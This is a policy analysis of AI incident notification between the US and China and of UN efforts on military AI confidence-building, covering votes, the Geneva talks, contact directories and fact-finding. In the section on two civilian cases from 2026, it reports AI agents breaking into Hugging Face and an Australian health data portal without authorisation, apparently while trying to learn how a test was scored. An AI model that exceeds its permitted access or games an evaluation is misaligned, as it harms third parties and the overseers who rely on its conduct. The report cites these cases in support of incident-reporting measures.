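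It is safest to assume that the channel does not cover military systems. Bessent has talked about models and their testing, and the Chinese text deals with military crises separately. If a private company's general-purpose model failed inside a military headquarters, each side's civilian officials could assume that officers would report the incident through the military line, while the officers assumed that the civilians would report it. A sentence in the memorandum could prevent this by making the armed forces responsible for any incident involving their own systems, whatever software those systems run.

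### Two civilian cases from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, though nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders, all running on an American company's software, and might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". A quick message that a test had gone wrong would at least have given the investigators another explanation to check against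 their logs.

The other case shows how late such a message could be. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health data portal without permission. The government did not learn of the breach until September, and OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

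Australia waited about three months even though it is an American ally. A government can't warn another about an event that a company has not detected or reported. If the company takes a week to report it, a channel that carries messages between the two capitals in a minute is hardly better than one that takes an hour. Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as a missing element of the proposed system. The US government could add it by requiring AI companies to report cross-border incidents to the office that runs the channel within a short deadline, even if they have not yet established the cause.

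### Hopes for a habit of talking

Supporters of the channel do not expect it to create trust. Sun argues that the two countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" that exists before anything goes wrong. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It would draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Godek and Elmgren think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

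The record of direct lines between the two countries is discouraging. Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in May 1999, although the two countries had set up a presidential hotline a year earlier. President Jiang did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls for hours.

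The military link has been no more reliable. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, though the link was meant for such conversations. Of these cases, this is the closest to a military AI incident, because an uncrewed craft had entered another country's airspace and China said it was a civilian airship that had been blown off course.

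The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model were also interrupted. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Their return supports the claim that regular, narrow talks can survive a bad period. But the two countries went without them for more than a year when relations were at their worst, which is when an incident would be hardest to explain.

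The unanswered calls have two common explanations, each with a different remedy. One is that Chinese officials could not speak until senior leaders had settled on a position. If so, each side could have a duty officer acknowledge every alert within minutes, using a fixed form that commits the government to nothing, and send a substantive reply later. American and Soviet ships had similar short signals for confirming that they had understood each other.

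The other explanation is that the silence was deliberate, because refusing a call expresses anger and leaves the other side guessing. If so, better equipment won't help. The two governments could promise to keep the incident channel open even when they suspend other talks, though such a promise is easy to break. They would have more reason to keep the promise if the channel carried warnings that the receiver needed for its own protection, such as a warning that a rogue AI agent was heading for its networks.

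Reliability also affects whether anyone sends a message. In the earlier example of a drone that fires across a border, a notice reduced the sender's expected loss from retaliation by 20 but caused a loss of 5 through disclosure. If a written notice reaches somebody with authority in time with probability *a*, and reveals the same information even when it arrives too late, the sender gains 20*a* on average and loses 5. Sending it is therefore worthwhile only if *a* is above 25%. For a lesser incident, where retaliation would bring a loss of 30 instead of 100, the notice reduces the expected loss by only 6, so *a* must exceed 83%. An unreliable channel would therefore carry even fewer messages about small incidents.

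Test messages would still give the people who run the mechanism some practice without revealing anything. The two offices could exchange one every day and rehearse a fictional incident every few months, including one that starts at night or on a public holiday. They could also send notices about incidents that are already public, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily within reach of both countries and that the question was whether they would use it effectively. Publishing a log of the test messages and how long each side took to acknowledge them would give outsiders some evidence of this before the first crisis.

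Abiri points out in Caixin that incident notification helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a small step in that direction. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

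## What has the United Nations done about military AI?

The United Nations has got governments talking about military AI, but it has not set up a channel for them to notify each other of incidents, a system for sharing lessons or any other agreed confidence-building measure. Since 2024 the General Assembly has commissioned a report, held three days of talks and begun to move towards a "structured dialogue". Separate talks on autonomous weapons have run for a decade and will continue until at least 2028. Progress is slow partly because the leading military powers can block decisions in every relevant UN forum except the General Assembly, which cannot bind them.

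### Who can decide what

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, including its First Committee | All 193 member states | By vote | Recommendations, reports, new rounds of talks |
| Disarmament Commission | All 193 member states | By consensus | Recommendations |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers | 128 parties decide; other states and outside groups can attend its expert talks | By consensus | New protocols that bind the states that accept them |
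| Security Council | 15 members | Nine votes and no veto from a permanent member | Binding decisions |

The First Committee votes on disarmament texts each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them again in December. A simple majority is enough in the committee, but Article 18 of the UN Charter requires two-thirds in the full Assembly for recommendations on international peace and security. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* states that a simple majority is enough in the Assembly too, but the main texts on military AI have passed easily enough to meet either threshold. The Assembly can start and fund talks, but governments do not have to follow its recommendations.

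Under a consensus rule, a single objection can stop a decision. Many states wanted the Disarmament Commission to agree recommendations on emerging technologies in 2026, but the United States opposed putting the subject on the agenda, and the commission met only informally, to discuss its own working methods. Military powers value the rule because it lets them stop anything they think would harm their security. This is also why many of them want to keep the talks on autonomous weapons inside the CCW.

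The Security Council is the UN's most powerful body but has done the least about military AI. South Korea convened a high-level debate there in September 2025, in which about 80 states and observers took part. According to UN Transcripts, one stated aim was to consider what role the Council might play. After a military AI incident, the Council could at least meet quickly, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The state responsible could use the meeting to explain itself. But the Council could not order an inquiry into an American, Russian or Chinese drone if that country vetoed it.

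### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

Until 2024, governments discussed military AI mainly in smaller groups outside the UN. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December that year, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The October 2024 draft had 22 sponsors, including the United States. Russia voted against it.

The resolution led to the Secretary-General's first report on military AI, published in June 2025. It summarises what governments submitted, "without prejudice to their individual positions", and lists the rules and principles that various states have proposed. The report is a useful record of governments' views, but they did not negotiate it and are not bound by it.

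The Netherlands and South Korea then proposed a follow-up, which became resolution 80/58. Its main addition was three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the session on 6 November 2025, records the Dutch delegate describing a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint. By then, 63 states had joined as co-sponsors.

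The UN secretariat estimated that the talks would cost only $77,600: $65,700 for interpreters and documents, $9,500 for two officials' travel, and $2,400 for sound and recording. It still warned that holding them would depend on whether the UN had the cash. Its first-year estimates for a new permanent UN forum on cyber security, which the committee approved at the same session, add up to nearly $1 million. A standing process on military AI would presumably cost something between the two.

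Opponents and doubters asked for separate votes on individual paragraphs. The committee held 14 such votes before voting on the whole text, and it kept every paragraph. The vote counts below come from the transcript.

| What the committee voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole resolution | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| Preamble: reference to human rights law | 145 | 1 | 11 |
| Paragraph 1: reference to human rights law | 144 | 1 | 12 |
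| Preamble: "responsible" use of AI | 148 | 2 | 7 |
| Paragraph 9: hold informal talks in Geneva | 148 | 3 | 6 |
| Paragraph 10: three days, open to experts and industry | 143 | 4 | 7 |

Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the final vote was 166 in favour, rather than 163, with the same five countries against: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December.

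The votes on individual paragraphs show that governments had more doubts about human rights law than about holding talks. India, for example, voted for the resolution but abstained on both references to human rights law, because it holds that only the law of war governs armed conflict. The United States rejected both references. A negotiator who wanted broad support for an incident-reporting scheme could probably leave human rights law out of the text without weakening the scheme, though some supporters of the resolution would object.

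States also objected to the word "responsible". Russia called it a Western concept unknown to the law of war. Iran suspected that it would be used to restrict other countries' access to technology. Mexico, which voted in favour, complained that member states had never agreed on what it meant and that the sponsors seemed to have decided for them. Notification is easier in this respect, because a government can report that a drone has lost its navigation without first agreeing on what responsible use would have been.

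A narrower resolution, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, received much less support. It called on nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans keep ultimate control over the weapons' use, and the committee passed it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, although President Biden had affirmed much the same principle with President Xi a year earlier. Disagreement was common in the committee that autumn, when delegates adopted only 14 of 63 texts without a vote, according to the United Nations.

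### Three days in Geneva

The talks, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN gathering devoted to military AI. Russia and China attended, but the United States did not.

*Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), an agenda from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), divides three days of talks into 13 sessions. Three sessions followed an AI system from design to disposal, and the others dealt with subjects such as terminology, current trends, capacity-building and next steps. On the first afternoon, delegates could compare how they test systems, and on the second day they could discuss what should lead a force to withdraw a system from service. Confidence-building measures appear in three of the session descriptions, always alongside other subjects. The most promising session, on the last morning, gave delegates one hour to cover all existing and proposed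 rules on military AI, including confidence-building measures. The agenda does not mention incidents or near misses.

It does ask whether differences in terminology "hinder dialogue and confidence building". This is a sensible place to start, because states that cannot agree on what AI safety means will struggle to agree on which failures to report. The American government did not attend, but a researcher from Johns Hopkins University opened that session with one from Tsinghua University. A speaker from the Russian foreign ministry's academy took part in the next session.

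Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants worried about faster decisions, AI errors and unintended escalation. They proposed remedies ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but they largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

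States agreed more about the form those talks should take. Just Security found that most wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and that many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Such a group admits every member state, usually meets over several years and reports back to the Assembly. Several states warned that its mandate would need careful thought, and suggested narrowing it to topics such as CBMs or how to design responsible systems. A narrower mandate would be an improvement on the discussions in June, which covered all of military AI.

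The Assembly had asked the disarmament office for a "written factual summary" of the talks, to reach the First Committee in the autumn. Such a summary records who proposed what without needing anyone's approval, so states could not block it but also do not have to stand by it. Russia had complained in advance that the status of any final report was unclear. It predicted a repeat of the May 2025 consultations in New York, where it said a few states had restated well-known positions. Russia was partly right, since the main positions did not move. But the sponsors also learned from the talks that most participants wanted a permanent process and that China would support one.

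### The October vote

The timing was awkward for the sponsors because the First Committee would meet in October 2026, but the CCW would not decide the future of its autonomous weapons talks until late November. A working group launched by the committee before then might duplicate the CCW's work or draw attention away from it, but waiting would delay the group by a year. Small delegations were also tired after recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space.

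On 30 October the committee adopted the third Dutch and South Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, which is apparently more modest than what many states had wanted in June. The name suggests regular meetings with a set agenda, which would be more than the informal talks of June but less than a group told to agree on recommendations.

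Support has grown a little each year, but the size of the vote doesn't show what the dialogue can do. For incidents, the important details are whether its mandate includes confidence-building measures, how often it meets, and whether participants can adopt conclusions or only exchange views. A dialogue that covers every use of military AI in a few days a year would have little time to discuss details such as the wording of a notification form.

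The full Assembly normally confirms the committee's texts in December. By 4 December it had passed at least one security resolution from this session, a Chinese text on peaceful uses of technology, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Almost nine-tenths of the UN's members supported the military AI text in committee, so the Assembly is very unlikely to reject it.

### Why the main players disagree

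**The United States** objects on grounds of sovereignty. Its delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution could lead to a global regime with central control over the technology and American forces. The delegate also pointed out that the Pentagon had been the first military to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons, and said Washington would discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN.

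The resolution created no rules, so the objection is to where talks might lead. That concern has some basis, because the UN's work on cyber security also began with study and discussion and now has a permanent forum. But the United States joined the consensus in favour of that forum at the same session where it voted against the talks on military AI, even though it objected to references to gender and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in the report behind the forum. It also insisted that the forum should not become expensive and that the UN should have no operational role in building countries' capacity beyond supporting voluntary schemes. The offer to talk elsewhere is also less persuasive now because, according to Just Security, Washington has suspended its own multilateral initiative, the Political Declaration on military AI.

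**Russia** said in Geneva that it could accept a dialogue on military AI if it worked by consensus, was open to all and included every major power. It also called the REAIM summits "destructive" and an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. The organisers had not invited Russia to the summits after its invasion of Ukraine. Taken literally, Russia's conditions rule out any UN process while the United States stays away. But Russia still came to Geneva, so it may be more flexible than it sounds, if only because attending lets it resist proposals it dislikes.

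Russia would prefer to use the Disarmament Commission, which it says could take up the subject at no extra cost. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, since American opposition had just kept that body from meeting formally. Belarus supports the same venue and criticizes the resolution, fairly, for not defining its key terms. Russia also thinks the UN exaggerates the risks, and argues that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. That may be true on average, but it is not a reason against notification, because states would still need a way to explain the mistakes that do happen.

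**China** voted for the 2025 resolution, attended the June talks and supported a new UN process. It used the American absence to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. China says it favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, though Just Security expects it to be cautious about anything that would limit its own forces. China gains from looking cooperative while the United States is absent, but its support still has value because publicly backing a UN dialogue will make it harder for China to refuse a modest measure that comes out of it, such as naming a point of contact for military AI.

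**The Netherlands and South Korea** want to bring in states that have not yet formed a policy as well as those that have. The Dutch statement to the committee, Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, says that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars or do the opposite, depending on who uses it. The two governments' patience has kept nearly every state involved, but a process without a fixed endpoint can go on for years without producing a measure that an officer could use. Both governments are also leading supporters of the REAIM summits, so Russia can easily argue that the UN track serves the same group of countries.

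**States that want binding law** think this approach concedes too much. Mexico told the committee that the countries already using military AI were setting the terms for those that were not, and criticised the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt belongs to the core group behind the resolution, but it objected to treating AI's opportunities as equal to its risks and wanted international law to apply fully to every military use. Many other states hope to begin with a treaty on autonomous weapons. They fear that without firm limits, armies will adopt whatever works on the battlefield, and protection of civilians will erode before rules are agreed.

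The main argument against a treaty is that states with strong armed forces might not join. They have seen AI work in recent wars and have little wish to restrict it, so a binding treaty might cover only countries that have few such systems. Their absence would weaken an incident procedure even more than a weapons limit, because a ban can still carry moral weight with states outside it, but a notification needs a willing sender and a willing receiver. If 170 states agreed on a procedure and the United States and Russia stayed out, it would not help in the crises people fear most, though it could still help when a drone strays between two smaller neighbours.

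Just Security suggests, as a compromise, a process that requires consensus, which might attract Washington and Moscow because each could block any outcome it could not accept. The cyber talks support this idea. They worked by consensus, reached a final report in 2025 despite the war in Ukraine, and led to a directory of national contacts. But they were slow, and Iran's delegate observed that 25 years of discussion had not settled how international law applies.

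A consensus rule may not be enough to bring in the United States, however. It opposed discussing emerging technologies in the Disarmament Commission, even though the Commission works by consensus and nothing could pass without US agreement. Its dislike of any UN role in AI evidently mattered more than that guarantee. Russia is more likely than the United States to join on those terms.

### The autonomous weapons talks

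The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up its group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. The group agreed on a text in Geneva in September 2026. According to anonymous sources cited in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours and removed phrases requiring states to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 also found that wording on human control had disappeared after three years of discussion.

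In November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged the treaty's review conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). The conference, which decides by consensus, agreed only to develop rules by 2028 (AP, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Opposition from arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether the rules would be binding. A year earlier, the First Committee, which does not require consensus, had voted on an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour, five against and eight abstaining.

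The deleted phrase would have helped with testing. If states had to operate their weapons predictably, testers would have had something specific to demonstrate, and a neighbouring state would have had grounds to ask for the evidence after an accident. The principles the group adopted in 2019 call for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. But it is unclear from public accounts whether the September text or the November decision provides for incident reporting or CBMs, so it would be unwise to count on either. Even if the final rules include such measures, they would probably not apply to a faulty early-warning program or a decision-support system that proposes the wrong target, because the talks cover only weapons.

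### UNIDIR's centre and forum

On the last day of the June talks, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. The centre combines research, training and meetings between governments and experts. UNIDIR held a global conference on AI, security and ethics over the next two days, and in October it announced a forum on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) described the forum as a response to dire concerns about the threat the technology could pose to humanity.

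A research institute can compare national policies, draft a sample incident report or invite officers to work through a fictional crisis without a vote. Officials can try out an idea at a workshop without committing their governments to it, which could be useful while Washington refuses formal UN talks on the subject. Companies can also attend, and they often know more about a fault than the ministry that bought the software. Just Security also describes the centre as a store of institutional knowledge. Diplomats usually change posts every few years, but permanent staff can remember what earlier delegations tried and why it failed.

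UNIDIR cannot make decisions for governments. It cannot require a ministry to hand over logs, promise that a rival will answer a call or authoritatively declare that an incident was an accident. Most of its money comes from voluntary contributions, so its programme depends partly on which governments are willing to pay and for what. Its researchers could quickly write a good notification form, but it would be of no use during an incident until defence ministries had adopted it, named the people who would receive it and ordered their duty officers to send it.

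## What could the United Nations do to build confidence?

The United Nations could help most by keeping an up-to-date contact list, agreeing on a common report form, collecting policies and lessons, and training officials in states with few experts. It is poorly placed to relay urgent warnings or settle who was at fault, because it works slowly and needs governments' permission for almost everything.

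The table shows what each service would need, including rough estimates of staffing. For comparison, a unit of four people supports the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

| Service | Mandate | Staff and money | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory of points of contact | A General Assembly resolution, or agreement to widen the UN's cyber directory | One or two officials to update and test it, paid from the regular budget | Each state chooses whether to name a contact and whether to answer messages |
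| Standard form for voluntary reports | A resolution asking the UN disarmament office to draft one | A few months of drafting, then one official to receive reports | Each state chooses what to report and who may read it |
| Repository of policies and lessons | No new mandate if UNIDIR runs it | One or two researchers, translation and a website, paid from donations | Each state chooses what to submit |
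| Technical help | A resolution, then requests from states that want help | Trainers and travel, probably the highest regular cost | The state that receives the help, and the donors |
| Neutral fact-finding | Authority for the Secretary-General to send a team on request | Experts on call, plus a large bill for each inquiry | The state that holds the wreckage and the state that holds the logs |

The General Assembly could approve any of these measures by a vote despite American opposition to a UN role, but the United States could still leave its entry in the directory blank.

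### The cyber directory

The closest precedent for a military AI directory is the UN's list of contacts for cyber incidents. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to UN expert reports of 2013 and 2015. States agreed to create the directory in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 countries. Digital Watch, which follows digital diplomacy, later counted 116 countries and nearly 300 contacts. By October 2025, more than 120 countries had listed contacts, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*.

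A directory helps in an incident only if both states are in it. The directory covered about 23% of all possible pairs of UN member states when it included 92 states, and it covers about 39% with 120. Each state that joins adds more pairs than the one before.

The UN disarmament office, UNODA, says it maintains the directory and gives officials nominated by states access to an online portal. It tests the list with "pings", emails that ask every contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours, and sent the first in June 2024. A reply shows that the address works and that somebody reads the messages, but not that this person could reach an air-defence commander at night. In March 2025 UNODA, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union ran a more demanding test, the first simulation exercise for the contacts. UNIDIR (2023) studied other organisations' directories before this one opened. It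 warned that contact details go out of date and found that only a few secretariats sent pings.

States have kept the directory's role narrow. Some objected to adding real-time information-sharing or a way to settle disputes, and to using the directory for political judgements about other states' conduct. States have not agreed on a standard message, although the disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025. The narrow scope probably made the directory easier for rivals to accept. According to Dominioni, proposals for tests and exercises won little support on their own in the early sessions, but gained more once their sponsors presented them as ways to make the directory work.

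The directory now belongs to the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on cyber security, which held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. The working group that preceded it called for regular pings and exercises, and noted that the directory could support confidence-building measures in general. The forum decides by consensus. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, members could not agree on an agenda in March and adopted one only in July.

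In the July debate, small states worried about having too many channels. According to the UN transcript, Vanuatu's delegate said that the same handful of officials often had to run the UN directory, a separate network under the cybercrime convention, links between technical response teams, and regional arrangements. Australia warned against overwhelming contacts with requests. A separate directory for military AI would add to the load, so it would be better to add a military contact to each state's existing entry.

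That change would need consensus, and the United States might not agree. But the European Union and Russia, which often disagree, both support the directory. The EU considers it useful where states have no existing contacts, according to a statement published by its diplomatic service, EEAS. NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association, reports that Russia's delegation also called for improving it.

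### A stray drone, step by step

Suppose the drone in the earlier example, which crosses a border at three in the morning after its navigation software fails, is unarmed. The two governments have no military hotline, but both have joined the cyber directory. The directory is for cyber incidents, which may not include a plain software fault. However, the drone's owner cannot yet rule out hacking, and the two governments' directory contacts can call each other in any case.

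| When | Who contacts whom | What the UN office does |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Both states name contacts, who answer the office's pings | Keeps the list and tests it |
| 3:00 | The drone's operator calls the duty officer at the owner's defence ministry | Nothing |
| Next | The duty officer wakes the owner's directory contact, probably a diplomat or a cyber specialist | Nothing |
| Next | That official finds the neighbour's contact in the portal and calls | Provides the portal |
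| Next | The neighbour's contact tries to find an air-defence commander | Nothing |
| Next | The commander decides whether to hold fire, and sends any questions back the same way | Nothing |
| Following weeks | The two governments discuss returning the drone, and the owner may file a report | Stores the report, if states have agreed on a form |

The office does not pass on the message, check whether it is true or advise the neighbour to believe it, and it may never learn that the incident happened.

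At 150 km/h, the drone would reach a town 50 km inside the border in 20 minutes, while a ping allows 24 hours for a reply. The warning also depends on four people answering in turn: the duty officer, the two directory contacts and the commander. If each has an 80% chance of answering in time at that hour, the warning has only a 41% chance of reaching the commander. If the owner's duty officer had a direct number for the neighbour's air-defence command, only two people would have to answer, and the chance would rise to 64%.

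A directory could supply that number if states listed their military duty desks in it and kept copies of the details in their own operations rooms before an incident. Two neighbours that expect such incidents would still do better with their own line, which they could test at night and with a much shorter deadline.

### How many states file returns?

The UN's main precedents for sharing lessons are forms that governments fill in every year. Since 1987 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects figures on weapons imports and exports, and another UN report covers military spending.

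| Scheme | Latest count | Share of eligible states |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber directory | More than 120 states (October 2025) | About 62% |
| BWC returns | 113 states (2024) | 60% |
| Register of Conventional Arms | 65 states (2024), down from 74 in 2023 | 34% |
| Report on Military Expenditures | 57 states (2024), down from 63 in 2023 | 30% |

The BWC total was a record. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected another record because 108 states had filed that year's return by 12 September 2025. The two arms figures come from UNODA, which called the decline slight. But reports to the Register have fallen steeply since the early 2000s, when it received more than 120 a year.

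The share of states that have joined the directory is a poor guide to how many would report AI incidents, because joining takes one nomination, whereas filing a return takes work every year. The Register's figures may also overstate how much states disclose. In its request for the 2026 reports, UNODA (2026) accepts "nil" reports and "rolling" nil returns, which stay valid for later years. These make it easy for a state with nothing to declare to take part, but they add little information.

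The UN's 2013 expert report on outer space recommended confidence-building measures without creating an annual form. Experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should exchange information on their space policies, warn of dangerous re-entries and tell others before deliberately destroying a satellite. They also wanted each measure to be clear, practical and verifiable by other states. Puscas draws on the group's work for the basic principles of confidence-building measures.

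States do not file returns on the space measures, so a participation rate cannot be calculated, but some of their conduct can be observed. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites without warning the United States, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter from the debris. The UN Disarmament Commission did not agree on recommendations for implementing the measures until 2023, ten years after the report.

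### Why participation rises or falls

Workload is the best-documented obstacle. At a workshop in 2024, the BWC support unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who prepare their countries' returns. A third spent more than two weeks on the task, and 42% had been doing it for only one or two years. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that Bhutan's delegate attributed missing returns mainly to a shortage of resources rather than of political will. The unit's chief said in a briefing that many officials also lack the legal authority to demand information from other ministries, according to *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), another automatic transcript. An official collecting AI incident reports would have the same trouble obtaining information unless the defence minister ordered the armed forces to supply it.

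Helping governments file their returns seems to work. The unit has held 55 training events since 2022, for 1,888 people from 145 of the treaty's parties. The number of parties that had never filed a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The unit credits both its outreach and greater interest among governments, and nobody can separate their effects. Donations paid for most of the outreach, and the unit warned that the gains could be reversed if the money stopped.

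States also fear revealing sensitive information. About 65% of the BWC returns filed by August 2025 were closed to the public, though every other party to the treaty, including rivals, could read them. In the cyber talks, a few states proposed being more open about their offensive and defensive capabilities, but the idea gained no wider support. A UN form for AI incidents should therefore ask only for details that a state could safely show to an enemy.

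Political disputes have hindered improvements to the BWC system more than states' use of it. Russia wants a new form on states' military biological work in other countries. Iran opposed a new procedure for updating the forms, which have barely changed since 1991. In December 2025 the treaty's annual meeting could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure and closed on the first day (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). CBW Events reported that about a dozen delegations spoke about the dispute and none explicitly supported Russia's position. But by August 2025, when the talks were already difficult, the unit had received 14 more returns than at the same point a year earlier.

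Officials may also reasonably doubt that anyone reads what they write. In the 2024 survey, only 7% of respondents regularly looked at other countries' returns, and 29% never did. The respondents were people who prepare returns, so interest elsewhere in their governments may be even lower. However, 77% saw value in discussing the returns together. States could apply this to military AI by holding a yearly meeting where engineers and officers discuss a few incident reports in detail. They would probably learn more from this than from a large number of unread reports.

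### Collecting lessons and helping small states

Delegates in the cyber talks often cited UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, a public collection of national policies, as a useful source. UNIDIR has a similar portal for AI. A repository of incident lessons would be harder to fill, because sharing a lesson means admitting a failure. UNIDIR could begin with published cases, such as the British report on the Patriot shootdown, and lessons from exercises.

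The UN could offer states technical help, such as drafting rules on how long units keep AI logs, training a duty officer or rehearsing a night-time warning. Small states may prefer help from the UN because an offer from a great power can come with pressure to buy its equipment or take its side. A delegate from Belarus, a close ally of Russia, said that a BWC training course was of high quality and free of politics.

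Funding assistance can still cause disputes. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States objected to wording that would let donors from outside the BWC, such as the European Union, fund assistance. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. The rules on who may donate to a military AI fund should be settled before it opens.

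### Neutral fact-finding

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. SIPRI counts this mechanism among the measures that support the ban on biological warfare. An investigation does not need a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it, but the investigators need a country's permission to enter. In March 2013 Syria's government asked for an inquiry, then argued over its scope, and the inspectors did not arrive until August. Within weeks they confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used near Damascus, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

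Such inquiries usually run into trouble when they try to assign blame. The Security Council created a separate body in 2015 to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. After it blamed government forces for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. The BWC also lets a state ask the Council to investigate a suspected breach. Russia did so in November 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for its draft resolution.

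An AI incident would be harder to investigate than a chemical attack. Sarin leaves traces in soil and blood that inspectors can test independently, whereas the owner of a drone usually holds the logs and the software. A UN team would need engineers who could read them, and few governments would open a weapon's software to foreigners. The team could more easily use the wreckage and the neighbour's radar records to establish where the drone flew, whether it was armed and what damage it did.

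A state that consents to UN monitoring can also stop cooperating later. UN military observers have monitored the ceasefire line in Kashmir since 1949, but India has not brought them a complaint since 1972 and restricts their work. This is one of the borders where a neutral account of a stray missile or drone would be most valuable. Neutral fact-finding is more promising for two smaller states that want to calm a dispute and have no ally they both trust. They could agree on the terms in advance, including that the team would report the facts and leave the two states to decide who was to blame.

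### Has any of these measures prevented a crisis?

There is no documented case of the cyber directory, the BWC returns or the Register preventing a crisis. This does not prove that the measures are useless, because a misunderstanding that a phone call cleared up might never become public. The public record of the cyber directory consists mostly of tests, exercises and statements of support. Argentina's delegate said in July that the directory's success would depend on states trusting it enough to use it when needed.

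At the July meeting, Tonga described how partners quickly helped it after an attack on its health system in 2025. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly blaming the attackers. Tonga credited this cooperation to relationships it had built over years, largely in a regional network of response teams. The case supports building relationships before an incident, but it does not show that a global contact list can replace them.

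The evidence for the BWC returns is no stronger. They did not prevent Russia's accusations about the laboratories in Ukraine, and the support unit stresses that they were not designed to assess compliance. Biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit, but the ban itself could explain the limited spread without the returns. The number of states that have never filed a return is falling, which is evidence that training increases reporting, but that is a more modest achievement than preventing a conflict.

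### What to leave to direct channels

The UN's main advantage is that it includes nearly every state. Two neighbours with no alliance, hotline or embassies between them can still appear in the same directory. A form that all member states helped to write is also easier for Russia or Iran to accept than one from NATO. These advantages matter most when there is no urgency and the information is not secret.

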